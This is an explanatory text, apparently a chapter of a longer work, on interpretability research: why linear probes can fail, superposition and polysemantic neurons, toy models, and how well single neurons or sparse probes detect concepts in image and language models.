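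The probe may also be reading the wrong token or averaging over too many. The two linear probes for Gemini differed mainly in how they combined the tokens, yet one missed nearly all the long attacks and the other missed very few. Von Klinski and colleagues trained probes on true and false statements. The probes' scores on separate prompts rose from 0.628 to 0.899 when they put the training statements in a chat format and read the activations at the token that ends the model's turn.

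A poor choice of layer has the same effect, and validation data don't always prevent it. If the validation data contain the same confound as the training data, validation will favor the layer where a probe best detects the confound. For two of the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, validation examples similar to the training data would have selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B. Von Klinski and colleagues instead used a separate deceptive role-play dataset to choose layers 22 and 36, which they considered an advantage for those probes.

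The labels may also divide the inputs differently than the network does, as "black" did in the Othello model. In that case, more labels of the same kind don't help.

Finally, the network may store the concept in a form that no linear probe can read, but how much this matters depends on how the probe is scored. Shi and colleagues give an example in which one dimension stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. A linear decoder can explain only half of the variance of f₁, however rare the features are, while a ReLU decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of it, or 99% when p is 0.01. But a linear probe that just has to detect f₁, using a threshold of 0.5, is wrong only when both features are active, which happens once in 10,000 inputs at the same p. The film review and the second digit of the onion code are harder cases because no threshold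 works for them.

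## Superposition and neurons that respond to several concepts

A neuron whose activation is f₁ − f₂ responds to two features, rising with one and falling with the other. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples that Dreyer and colleagues found near the end of ResNet50, an image network. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground, and a third to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that it seems rare for a neuron in a large language model to match one clear feature.

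Neurons that respond to several concepts are called polysemantic. The main explanation for them is superposition, in which a network stores a layer's features in overlapping directions but can still recover them. This typically lets the layer hold more features than it has neurons. Polysemanticity can also have other causes.

### The rotation test

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores one concept as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one concept. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes the first to (0.71, 0.71) and the second to (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons now respond to both concepts. The directions are still perpendicular, because their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. A probe along either direction therefore measures its own concept without interference from the other.

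Shi and colleagues use this rotation to separate the two ideas. Rotating the axes changes which features each neuron responds to, but it doesn't change the dot products between storage directions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* goes further and treats polysemanticity as simply a consequence of the choice of axes. This fits the example above, but it can't be the whole explanation for a layer with more features than neurons, because no rotation could give every feature its own axis.

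Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore define superposition by the directions and not by the neurons. They start from a layer that encodes more features than it has neurons, with activations h = Az. A set of those features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- Interference: each feature's storage direction has a non-zero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set.
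- Recoverability: a single decoder recovers every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, for some small tolerance ε.

Here R² is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's average squared error to the feature's variance, so a perfect decoder scores 1 and one that does no better than always guessing the feature's average scores 0. The rotated pair fails the first condition, and a set of directions that overlap so much that the layer loses information fails the second.

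Prieto and colleagues also distinguish linear superposition, where a linear decoder is accurate enough, from non-linear superposition, where only a non-linear decoder is. The vectors for "cat" and "happy", (1, 0) and (1, 1), overlap, but a linear probe can recover each feature exactly. The features in f₁ − f₂ are in non-linear superposition when they are rare.

"Cat" and "happy" are only two concepts in two neurons, so features can meet both conditions without outnumbering the neurons. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" more narrowly, for layers with more features than dimensions. Overlap between two directions is therefore not enough to show superposition in their sense.

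### Interference and why sparsity makes it cheap

A probe's reading is the signal from its own concept, (bᵢ·aᵢ)zᵢ, plus interference from the other concepts, Σ_{j≠i} (bᵢ·aⱼ)zⱼ. An absent concept has zⱼ = 0, so interference comes only from other concepts that are active on the input.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Two neurons can store red, green and blue if the three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Reading along the red direction gives

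red − 0.5 × green − 0.5 × blue

For pure red, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative ones into zeros, which recovers the colour exactly. For red and green both at full strength, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU leaves the right two colours at half strength. For white, which is all three at full strength, the directions cancel and the layer outputs (0, 0), the same as for black, so no decoder can tell white from black. But if at most two of the three colours are present at once, each resulting colour has its own pair of activations, and a suitable non-linear decoder could recover it exactly.

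Some overlap is unavoidable when the number of concepts m exceeds the number of neurons d, because a d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. One can also calculate the minimum. If all storage directions have length 1, Shi and colleagues give the bound

Σ_{i≠j} (aᵢ·aⱼ)² ≥ m(m − d)/d

To see why, put all the dot products in an m × m table, AᵀA. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most d of them are non-zero. The sum of the table's squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues each equal m/d. That minimum is m²/d, and subtracting the diagonal's contribution of m leaves m(m − d)/d. The three colours reach this bound, with six ordered pairs that each contribute 0.25, for a total of 1.5.

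The minimum is small when spread over all m(m − 1) ordered pairs. A layer of 1,000 neurons could store a million concepts with a typical overlap of about 0.03 between two concepts. If ten other concepts are active at full strength and their overlaps have random signs, the interference is typically about 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. With a thousand others active, the interference is about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the stored concepts are active on any one input.

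Sparsity also makes it rare for two particular concepts to be active at the same time. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines an "effective interference" that takes this into account. For directions of length 1 and concepts that are either present or absent, it is the cosine between the directions multiplied by the probability that both concepts are active. Two concepts that never occur together have an effective interference of zero, whatever the angle between their directions.

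This measure does not count false alarms, which matter for a detector. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a probe along the first outputs 0.5 whenever the second concept is active alone. Sparsity makes such errors less frequent, but removing them takes a non-linear step, such as a threshold above 0.5. Superposition therefore causes little error only when the concepts are sparse and small outputs are filtered out.

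### Toy models of superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would find such arrangements by itself. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so they made up their own. Each of m features is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the m values into d numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

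h = Az
z′ = ReLU(Aᵀh + c) = ReLU(AᵀAz + c)

Elhage and colleagues write this as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each column of A serves as both the storage direction and the reading direction for its feature, and c adds a constant to each reading. Training minimises the total over all inputs of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(zᵢ − z′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how heavily the loss penalizes errors on feature i. It represents how useful the feature is for the network's task.

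In one experiment, the model had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were always active, the model represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. A version without the ReLU did this at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the model stored more than five features as the inputs became sparser. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When the inputs were very sparse, all the features shared dimensions.

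When the five features were always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles in its two dimensions. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two opposite pairs, in the shape of a cross, and ignored the fifth. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, a feature active at full strength gives a reading of 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along its two neighbours and −0.81 along the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings. Adding a constant of −0.31 also removes the 0.31s, but it lowers the correct reading to 0.69. The trained model used a slightly negative constant and longer directions, which offset the reduction.

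The reason for this behaviour is clearest on inputs with a single feature active at full strength. The loss over all such inputs is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|aᵢ|² + cᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(aᵢ·aⱼ + cⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the model stores more features. The second is the loss from interference, and the ReLU makes it zero for any pair of directions at more than 90 degrees if the constants are zero. In the linear model, negative interference adds as much to the loss as positive interference, so storing an extra feature never reduces the total loss. The formula covers only inputs with one active feature, but these make up a larger share of the inputs with any active features as sparsity rises. With five features at 90% sparsity, about 59% of inputs have no active feature, 33% have one and only 8% have more.

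Suppose one neuron has to store two independent features, z₁ and z₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If it stores only z₁ and the decoder always guesses 0 for z₂, the expected squared error is p. If it stores z₁ − z₂, two ReLUs recover both features unless both are active, so the expected squared error is 2p². By this calculation, from Shi and colleagues, sharing the neuron gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Elhage and colleagues trained models of this size and found that they switched abruptly between dropping a feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it the whole dimension.

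*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), by Scherlis and colleagues, points to the same role for sparsity in a different model, a quadratic one with independent features. As Shi and colleagues describe the result, sharing dimensions can be optimal in this model only if the features' kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare large values. A feature present 1% of the time has a kurtosis of about 98, and any feature present less than 21% of the time is above the threshold.

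Superposition also makes a model easier to fool, because small changes to many unrelated features add up to a large change in the reading of one. As superposition formed, the toy model became more than three times as vulnerable to inputs designed to exploit this. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition. They also consider the neat shapes at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

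One unrealistic assumption is that the features are independent. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of model on Wikipedia passages, with each input marking which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage. Words that tend to occur together received similar directions, so "December" added to the reading for "Christmas". This interference often shifts the reading in the right direction, because a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas too.

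Arrangements of this kind also need smaller weights. To filter out interference, the model needs directions with a length of about 1, so their squared lengths add up to roughly m, while a solution that relies on correlations needs a total of only d. Clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but penalising large weights brought them back at 800. The months formed a circle, as they do in language models, and the same circle appeared in the raw word counts. This suggests that the circles found by Engels and colleagues may partly reflect which words occur together, although a model that reconstructs lists of words is far simpler than a language model.

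Such interference can cause a probe to make errors. If the probe uses the direction in which the network stores "Christmas", passages about December raise its score even when they don't mention Christmas. As with other confounds, test data in which the two topics usually appear together would hide most of these errors.

### Why concepts might line up with neurons

In the toy model above, rotating the hidden layer leaves the output unchanged, because (RA)ᵀ(RA) = AᵀA for any rotation R. According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream of a transformer is similar, because one could rotate everything the layers add to it and reverse the rotation in the weights that read from it. They say such a space has no privileged basis. A single coordinate of the residual stream is then one direction among many, and there is little reason to expect it to match a concept.

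Inside an MLP layer of a transformer, a non-linear function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on the neurons' axes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. A feature with its own neuron can pass through the ReLU without other features affecting whether the neuron is on or off. This favors aligning features with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it, and superposition works against this alignment.

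To see the two forces together, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of the toy model:

h = ReLU(Az)
z′ = ReLU(Aᵀh + c)

They gave it ten features and five neurons, and varied how often each feature was active.

| How often each feature is active | What the trained model does |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Five features have a neuron each, and the model drops the rest |
| 20% to 50% | The three most important features have a neuron each, and two neurons share the next three |
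| 5% to 8% | Eight features share all five neurons |
| 4% or less | Each feature activates its own pair of neurons |

In the last row, the ten features use all ten possible pairs of five neurons. In the second row, the same layer contains both neurons that respond to one concept and polysemantic neurons. Finding a few neurons of one kind therefore doesn't show that the rest are of the same kind.

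The experiment has two limitations. For each setting, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 models and showed the one with the lowest loss, so a typical training run may look less tidy. The task also doesn't require the ReLU in the middle of the model, and the model bypasses it when it can. In another experiment, they had a network compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires a ReLU, and found that it could do this even for features in superposition. Networks may therefore calculate with overlapping features as well as store them.

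### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but so do several other explanations. In the simplest, rotation, a layer has room for every feature but gives them perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. This is most likely where the architecture doesn't favor any basis, but it can also happen in an MLP layer if training only weakly favors aligning features with neurons. When features are rare, two of them seldom pass through the ReLU together, so giving them separate neurons does little to reduce the loss.

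Neurons can also become polysemantic because of chance at the start of training. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a paper by Lecomte and colleagues, shows that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature. A network begins with random weights, so one neuron happens to respond slightly more to a given feature than the others do. Training strengthens that response. If something also pushes the layer to use few neurons at a time, such as noise or a penalty on activations, this neuron can become the only one that represents the feature. Sometimes the same neuron starts with the strongest response to each of two features and ends up representing both.

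If each feature's best neuron is equally likely to be any of the layer's d neurons, two given features share one with probability 1/d, so the expected number of sharing pairs among m features is m(m − 1)/(2d). For 256 features and 4,096 neurons this is about 8, even though the layer has sixteen times as many neurons as features. Training separates some of these pairs, but with a ReLU on the output, a neuron can keep two features if one raises its activation and the other lowers it. In Lecomte and colleagues' basic model, two features are never active at once, so sharing a neuron doesn't increase the error. Features that often occur together would probably end up on separate neurons.

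Two features that share a neuron in this way have opposite directions, and the model can recover both. They meet the two conditions of Prieto and colleagues even though the layer has spare neurons. This case differs from the superposition studied by Elhage and colleagues in the number of features, not in whether they overlap.

A neuron may also seem polysemantic because the researcher and the network divide the inputs differently. Clock faces and combination locks both have a round dial with marks around the edge, so the ResNet50 neuron that responds to both may partly detect a single feature, "dial", which people split into finer concepts. (The tall birds are harder to explain.) In other cases the network needs a combination of concepts for a calculation. For example, it can multiply two quantities using

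xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

with some neurons responding to x + y and others to x − y. Each of these neurons responds to both x and y, but there are only two quantities and nothing is short of room.

In language models, a neuron may respond to a word with several meanings. If the neuron is active for "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers, a researcher who labels texts by topic will count two unrelated concepts, even though the neuron may detect only the word.

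The table lists the main evidence that would support each cause.

| Cause | Do the storage directions overlap? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More features than neurons | Yes | A decoder recovers more features from the layer than it has neurons |
| Rotated axes | No | A rotation gives every feature its own axis |
| Chance at initialisation | Yes, in the model of Lecomte and colleagues | The layer has spare neurons, and retraining from new random weights changes which features share |
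| Different division of concepts | Not necessarily | Later layers treat the apparently unrelated inputs alike |
| Shared word | Not necessarily | The response disappears when a synonym replaces the word |

Several causes can operate in one layer, and some of these tests are less conclusive than they seem. Different training runs may group features differently under superposition too. However, Elhage and colleagues found that features that rarely occur together tend to share a dimension, so groups that stay the same across runs would count against pure chance. Widening the layer is another useful test. Sharing caused by a lack of room should disappear once every feature can have its own dimension, whereas chance sharing should decline gradually, in proportion to 1/d.

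### Evidence from trained language models

Counting polysemantic neurons gives the least direct evidence of superposition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for each class in a dataset. The sets for positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60% of their neurons, which the paper interprets as a high degree of polysemanticity. However, two random sets of this size would share about 30%, and a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would belong to both sets. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that neurons respond to unrelated concepts, and weaker evidence of superposition.

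Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the apparent sharing of neurons between concepts comes from ambiguous words. They used 407 words with at least two meanings and nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. For each word, they compared the activations of MLP neurons in pairs of sentences where the word, the meaning, both or neither stayed the same. In every model, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

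Some of this probably carries over from the input word vectors. Ait Hou and Hwa calculate how much more a shared word raises similarity than a shared meaning does, as a fraction of the difference between the most and least similar kinds of pair. This fraction is between 0.71 and 0.88 in the models' initial word vectors. In GPT-2 it falls from 0.74 to 0.29 through the layers, as expected if the model gradually disambiguates the word.

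The number of neurons that count as polysemantic depends on how one measures polysemanticity. When a standard score labelled a neuron polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated it shared a word instead of showing two different concepts. This figure applies only to a dataset built from ambiguous words. After correcting the score for neurons that detect words, Ait Hou and Hwa removed the label from 6.5% of the polysemantic neurons in one layer of GPT-2 and from 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a conservative estimate, but it suggests that ambiguous words inflate the count without explaining most of it.

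Ivanitskiy and colleagues write that there is now ample evidence of superposition in trained models. They cite work in which the vector for "tie" was a sum of several directions, including ones related to clothing and to sports results, and work that used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations of two language models into recognisable concepts. These results show that sums of a few directions describe activations well. They are weaker evidence about how many features the network has, because the researcher chooses how many directions an autoencoder can learn. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

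The performance of larger models is less direct evidence of superposition. When features greatly outnumber neurons, the smallest possible average squared overlap between features is about 1/d, where d is the layer's width, so doubling the width halves this minimum. Shi and colleagues describe a geometric argument that, under certain conditions, a model's loss should fall in the same proportion. Measurements on language models are consistent with this, but Shi and colleagues regard the mechanism as unproven, and loss could fall with width for other reasons.

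The clearest case of superposition is at the input of a language model. A typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the vector for each token has only a few thousand coordinates. The model has to distinguish more tokens than it has dimensions, so many of their directions must overlap. This is also the easiest case, because only one token is present at each position. Deeper layers combine information from many tokens, and nobody knows all the features they store or how many are active at once.

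## Why single neurons are unreliable concept detectors

In neuron-level probing, researchers look for a concept in individual neurons instead of in a weighted sum over the whole layer. If one neuron tracked "is written in French", its activation alone would be a detector, and researchers would know where in the network to look. But many neurons respond to several concepts, so a detector based on a single neuron often gives false positives.

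The simplest method scores each neuron separately. The researcher records the neuron's activation on labelled examples and computes a score, such as the activation's AUC or the difference between its averages on positive and negative examples. A sparse probe is a compromise between one neuron and the whole layer. It is a linear probe in which at most n neurons have nonzero weights.

Finding the best n neurons is hard because there are so many combinations. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 2 × 10²⁴ sets of eight. Researchers therefore usually rank neurons by their individual scores, keep the top n and train a new probe on those. Gurnee and colleagues credit Antverg and Belinkov (2021) with the warning that such experiments can confuse the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. The new probe may score well because the ranking found the right neurons, or because the probe made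 good use of mediocre ones.

### Three concepts in two neurons

The smallest example uses the arrangement that stored three colours in two neurons. Concepts 1, 2 and 3 have storage directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Neuron 2 looks like the best neuron for detecting concept 2, because concept 2 raises it by 0.87 and concept 1 doesn't affect it. The table compares this neuron with a probe along the storage direction of concept 2.

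| Active concepts | Activations | Neuron 2 | Probe along concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.87) | −0.87 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

Neuron 2 is 0 when no concept is active and also when concepts 2 and 3 are both active, because their effects on it cancel. No threshold on neuron 2 can separate these two cases. The probe can separate them because it also uses neuron 1, which is 0 in the first case and −1 in the second. The probe's output is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, and a threshold of 0.25 classifies all seven rows correctly. Neuron 1 alone would be a poor detector of concept 2, since concept 3 lowers it by as much as concept 2 does.

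For concept 1, however, neuron 1 is as good as any probe. It gives the same readings as a probe along (1, 0), and a threshold of 0.25 again classifies every row correctly. Superposition therefore doesn't rule out good single-neuron detectors. A neuron works well if the concept's storage direction lies close to the neuron's axis, but with three concepts and two neurons, at least one concept must lack such a neuron.

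### Many concepts in a thousand neurons

In a larger layer, the same problem appears as noise. Suppose a layer has d = 1,000 neurons, every storage direction is random with length 1, and 19 other concepts are active at full strength on each input. Storage directions in a real network are unlikely to be completely random, so this example is only an illustration.

Let the probe use some of the neurons, weighting each by the concept's own storage direction, and let s be the share of that direction's squared length that lies in those neurons. When the concept is present, it adds s to the reading. Each of the other concepts adds a random amount with a typical size of √(s/d), so all 19 together typically add √(19s/d). Dividing the signal by this interference gives

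signal / interference = s / √(19s/d) = √(ds/19)

For a set of n typical neurons, s = n/d, so the ratio simplifies to √(n/19). If the interference is normally distributed, the AUC is Φ(ratio/√2).

| Neurons used | Share s | Signal / interference | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical neuron | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| The best single neuron | 0.012 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 100 typical neurons | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.95 |
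| The best 100 neurons | 0.44 | 4.8 | over 0.999 |
| All 1,000 neurons | 1 | 7.3 | almost 1 |

A typical neuron detects the concept barely better than chance, although the layer contains enough information to detect it almost perfectly. The best 100 neurons together detect it about as well as 440 typical ones. But even the best single neuron has an AUC of only 0.71, because the concept's direction is random and therefore spread over all the neurons.

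If the network instead stores the concept along one neuron's axis, then s = 1 for that neuron alone and, by the formula, it detects the concept as well as the full probe does. How reliable single neurons are therefore depends on how much of each storage direction a trained network concentrates in a few neurons, which has to be measured experimentally.

### Single filters in image networks

Researchers made some of the first systematic comparisons on image networks, where the counterpart of a neuron is a filter, which the network applies at every position in the image. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared the best single filter for each concept with a weighted sum of all the filters in a layer, mainly in AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs. The study used over 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes. The two tasks were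 to decide whether an image contained a concept and to mark the pixels where it appeared.

On average, the weighted sum did better than a single filter at both tasks, from the first layer onwards. Even for colours, it did up to four times as well. Fong and Vedaldi then limited how many fifth-layer filters the weighted sum could use. Performance at deciding whether a concept was present stopped improving by about 50 filters for most categories, and by only about 15 for scenes. Performance at marking pixels peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours.

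The best single filter beat the weighted sum of many filters for 12% of concepts in the first task and 24% in the second, again in the fifth layer. These exceptions reflect the training data more than the network. Of the weighted sum's 133 failures in the first task, 103 involved concepts with at most 20 positive training examples, where it overfits easily. Many of its failures in the second task also involved concepts with few examples, and others involved very small objects. A single neuron can therefore be the better detector when labels are very scarce, even if the concept is spread over many neurons.

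Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts had the same best filter. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were the best choice for at least 20 concepts in the pixel task and at least 30 in the other. Some sharing was inevitable, because there were 10.7 concepts per filter in one task and 18.6 in the other. The concepts that shared a filter were sometimes related. One filter in the fifth layer was the best choice for sheep, horses and cows, and seemed to respond to the torso of a farm animal.

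### What the strongest examples hide

A common way to interpret a neuron without labels is to read the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the result can depend on which texts the researcher searches. They took about 625,000 sentences from four collections and, for each neuron, read the ten from each collection that activated it most. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, its top examples began with dates and described historical events, and in novels they showed characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

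Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen it. Both found a pattern for 80% of neurons, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. Yet the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and that sentences close together in that space tend to be similar. If so, the ten sentences furthest along any direction will often have something in common, whatever the direction represents. The annotators' readiness to see patterns may have added to the effect.

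This is weaker evidence against neurons than it looks. Bolukbasi and colleagues used coordinates of the layer's final output instead of the units inside an MLP layer, and there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with the axes of that output. Random directions also produced the same illusion, with patterns in 82% of cases. The experiment does show that a clear pattern in the top examples from one dataset is weak evidence of what a neuron, or any other direction, represents.

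An explanation based only on the few images that activate a neuron most also leaves out nearly all of the neuron's effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. Averaged over all neurons, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, so a top image mattered more than an average one. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

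One neuron in the last group of layers responded to skiing and snow at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A researcher who looked only at the top images would call it a snow detector, but it would either miss a lot of snow or flag a lot of dogs, depending on the threshold. Another neuron in the same layers responded mostly to birds, with the type of bird varying by activation level. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, roughly as one would expect from superposition.

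### Sparse probes on seven language models

Gurnee and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on language models. They studied seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and about 12,000 to 524,000 neurons. Here "neuron" means a unit inside an MLP layer, after its non-linear step. They trained probes for more than 100 concepts from ten groups, including natural and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words, formatting in LaTeX documents and facts about people, such as their occupation.

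For each concept and layer, they first kept the 1,024 neurons whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples. They then compared several ways of choosing up to eight of these neurons. The simplest method took those with the largest differences. The most elaborate searched for the set that provably gave the best classifier, but it considered only the top 50 neurons and often reached its one-minute time limit. They trained a logistic regression on each chosen set. The table gives F1 scores on test data, averaged over models and concepts.

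| Neurons in the probe | Random neurons | Largest difference in means | Search for the best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.884 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.902 |

The best single neuron did much better than a random one, so information about these concepts is far from evenly spread across neurons. Adding seven more neurons raised the average F1 by only 0.06 to 0.07. The elaborate search took about 180 times as long as the simple ranking and was hardly more accurate. These scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best layer for each model and concept.

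The averages also hide large differences between concepts. Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for falsehood, using a dataset of true and false completions of factual statements. Sparse probes did badly, and accuracy kept rising as neurons were added, reaching 90% in the best layer with about 1,024 neurons. They suspected that even this probe was detecting the model's reaction to an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

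Larger models didn't always use fewer neurons for a concept. As models grew, programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect from a few neurons, but detection of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. A larger model may also divide a broad concept among several neurons. For example, a smaller model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet.

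### Neurons for compound words

Scores like these depend on the negative examples in the dataset. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meanings differ from those of their parts. For each compound, they collected 2,000 short passages ending in it, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different one. Many individual neurons separated the compound from these negatives almost perfectly.

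The same neurons were poor detectors in ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases in a much larger collection of text. One neuron in an early layer of the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". The original test contained no such phrases, so it could not reveal these false positives.

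Combining a few such neurons worked much better. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security", but each also responded, sometimes more strongly, to many other phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text. To see why, suppose each neuron's activation is 2 for "social security" and up to 3 for other phrases, and that no other phrase activates more than one of them. Any threshold low enough to detect "social security" with a single neuron then also detects some other phrases. The sum is 6 for "social security" and at most 3 for anything else, so a threshold of 4 separates them without error.

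Compound words suit this arrangement because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so the sum never represents two of them at once.

### A neuron for French

The same study also found neurons that seem to track one concept. Gurnee and colleagues expected such neurons for properties of a whole passage, such as its language, because these properties are useful to the model on almost every token and can appear alongside many other concepts. They trained probes on activations averaged over each passage, then checked the chosen neurons token by token.

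One neuron was active almost only on French text. Others responded to the programming language Go or to patent documents. The Go neuron was active on the word "return" only when the code was in Go, although many programming languages use that word. This suggests that such neurons help the model interpret tokens whose meaning depends on context.

A neuron still matches its label only approximately. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and many of the neurons for programming languages don't activate on comments within the code. The French texts in the probing dataset all came from the European Parliament, so a probe trained on them could have found a particular style or subject instead of the language. Contrasting them with the same kind of text in other languages makes this less likely. Gurnee and colleagues believe that these neurons do respond to one concept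 but say that proving it is extremely difficult, because it requires defining exactly what counts as French and then ruling out very rare other inputs that activate the neuron.

### Why superposition remains an inference

Gurnee and colleagues consider the compound-word neurons the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. They infer superposition from two claims, because proving it would require listing more features than the layer has neurons.

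The first reason is that there are more features than neurons. They argue, for instance, that GPT-3 probably knows the names of more people than it has neurons (about five million). Most names span several tokens, so the model must use non-linear computation to recognise them. The argument is plausible, but it isn't based on a count of features in any layer they studied.

The second claim is that the neurons' axes matter to how the network represents concepts. If they didn't, polysemantic neurons could be the result of rotated axes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training single-neuron probes for compound words and comparing the top 50 neurons in a layer with the top 50 directions from a random set of axes. The neurons had higher F1 scores, which we would not expect if their axes were just a random rotation.

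The weights offer a third, indirect sign. In a simple construction, a model stores N features evenly around a circle in two dimensions, with only one feature active at a time. For a ReLU to recover that feature and cancel all the others, the squared length L of each direction and the bias c must satisfy

L(1 − cos(2π/N)) = 1 and c = −L cos(2π/N)

With five features, L is 1.45 and c is −0.45. With 100, L is about 507 and c about −506. More features therefore require larger weights and more negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the models' layers, where the compound-word neurons are. They acknowledge that other causes could produce the same pattern, and that the construction describes how features share a space between layers, not how they share neurons.

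A probe that improves as it gains neurons is not enough to show superposition. A model may have one neuron for whether a person is alive, one for whether she is female and one for whether she plays football. A probe for "living female footballer" would then do badly with one neuron and well with three, even though each neuron tracks a single concept. "Athlete" could similarly be spread over separate neurons for each sport. Most athletes would activate only one of those neurons, whereas all three neurons in the "social security" example were active together. Checking whether neurons are active together doesn't help distinguish superposition from combinations such as "living female footballer", because all three neurons are active there too.

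### Removing neurons

A neuron can detect a concept well and still matter little to the network. Researchers usually test how much a neuron matters by ablation, which means fixing its activation at zero or at its average and measuring how much worse the network performs. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed a neuron that detects French in the smallest Pythia model, the loss on French text rose by 8%, while the loss on other text barely changed. In the largest model, ablating one such neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. Larger models may have other neurons that partly duplicate its function.

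Removing the neurons that best detected people's sex, occupation and whether they were alive had very little effect on the models' answers about these facts. The models may have computed the facts elsewhere, with these neurons only responding to them, or they may have backup neurons.

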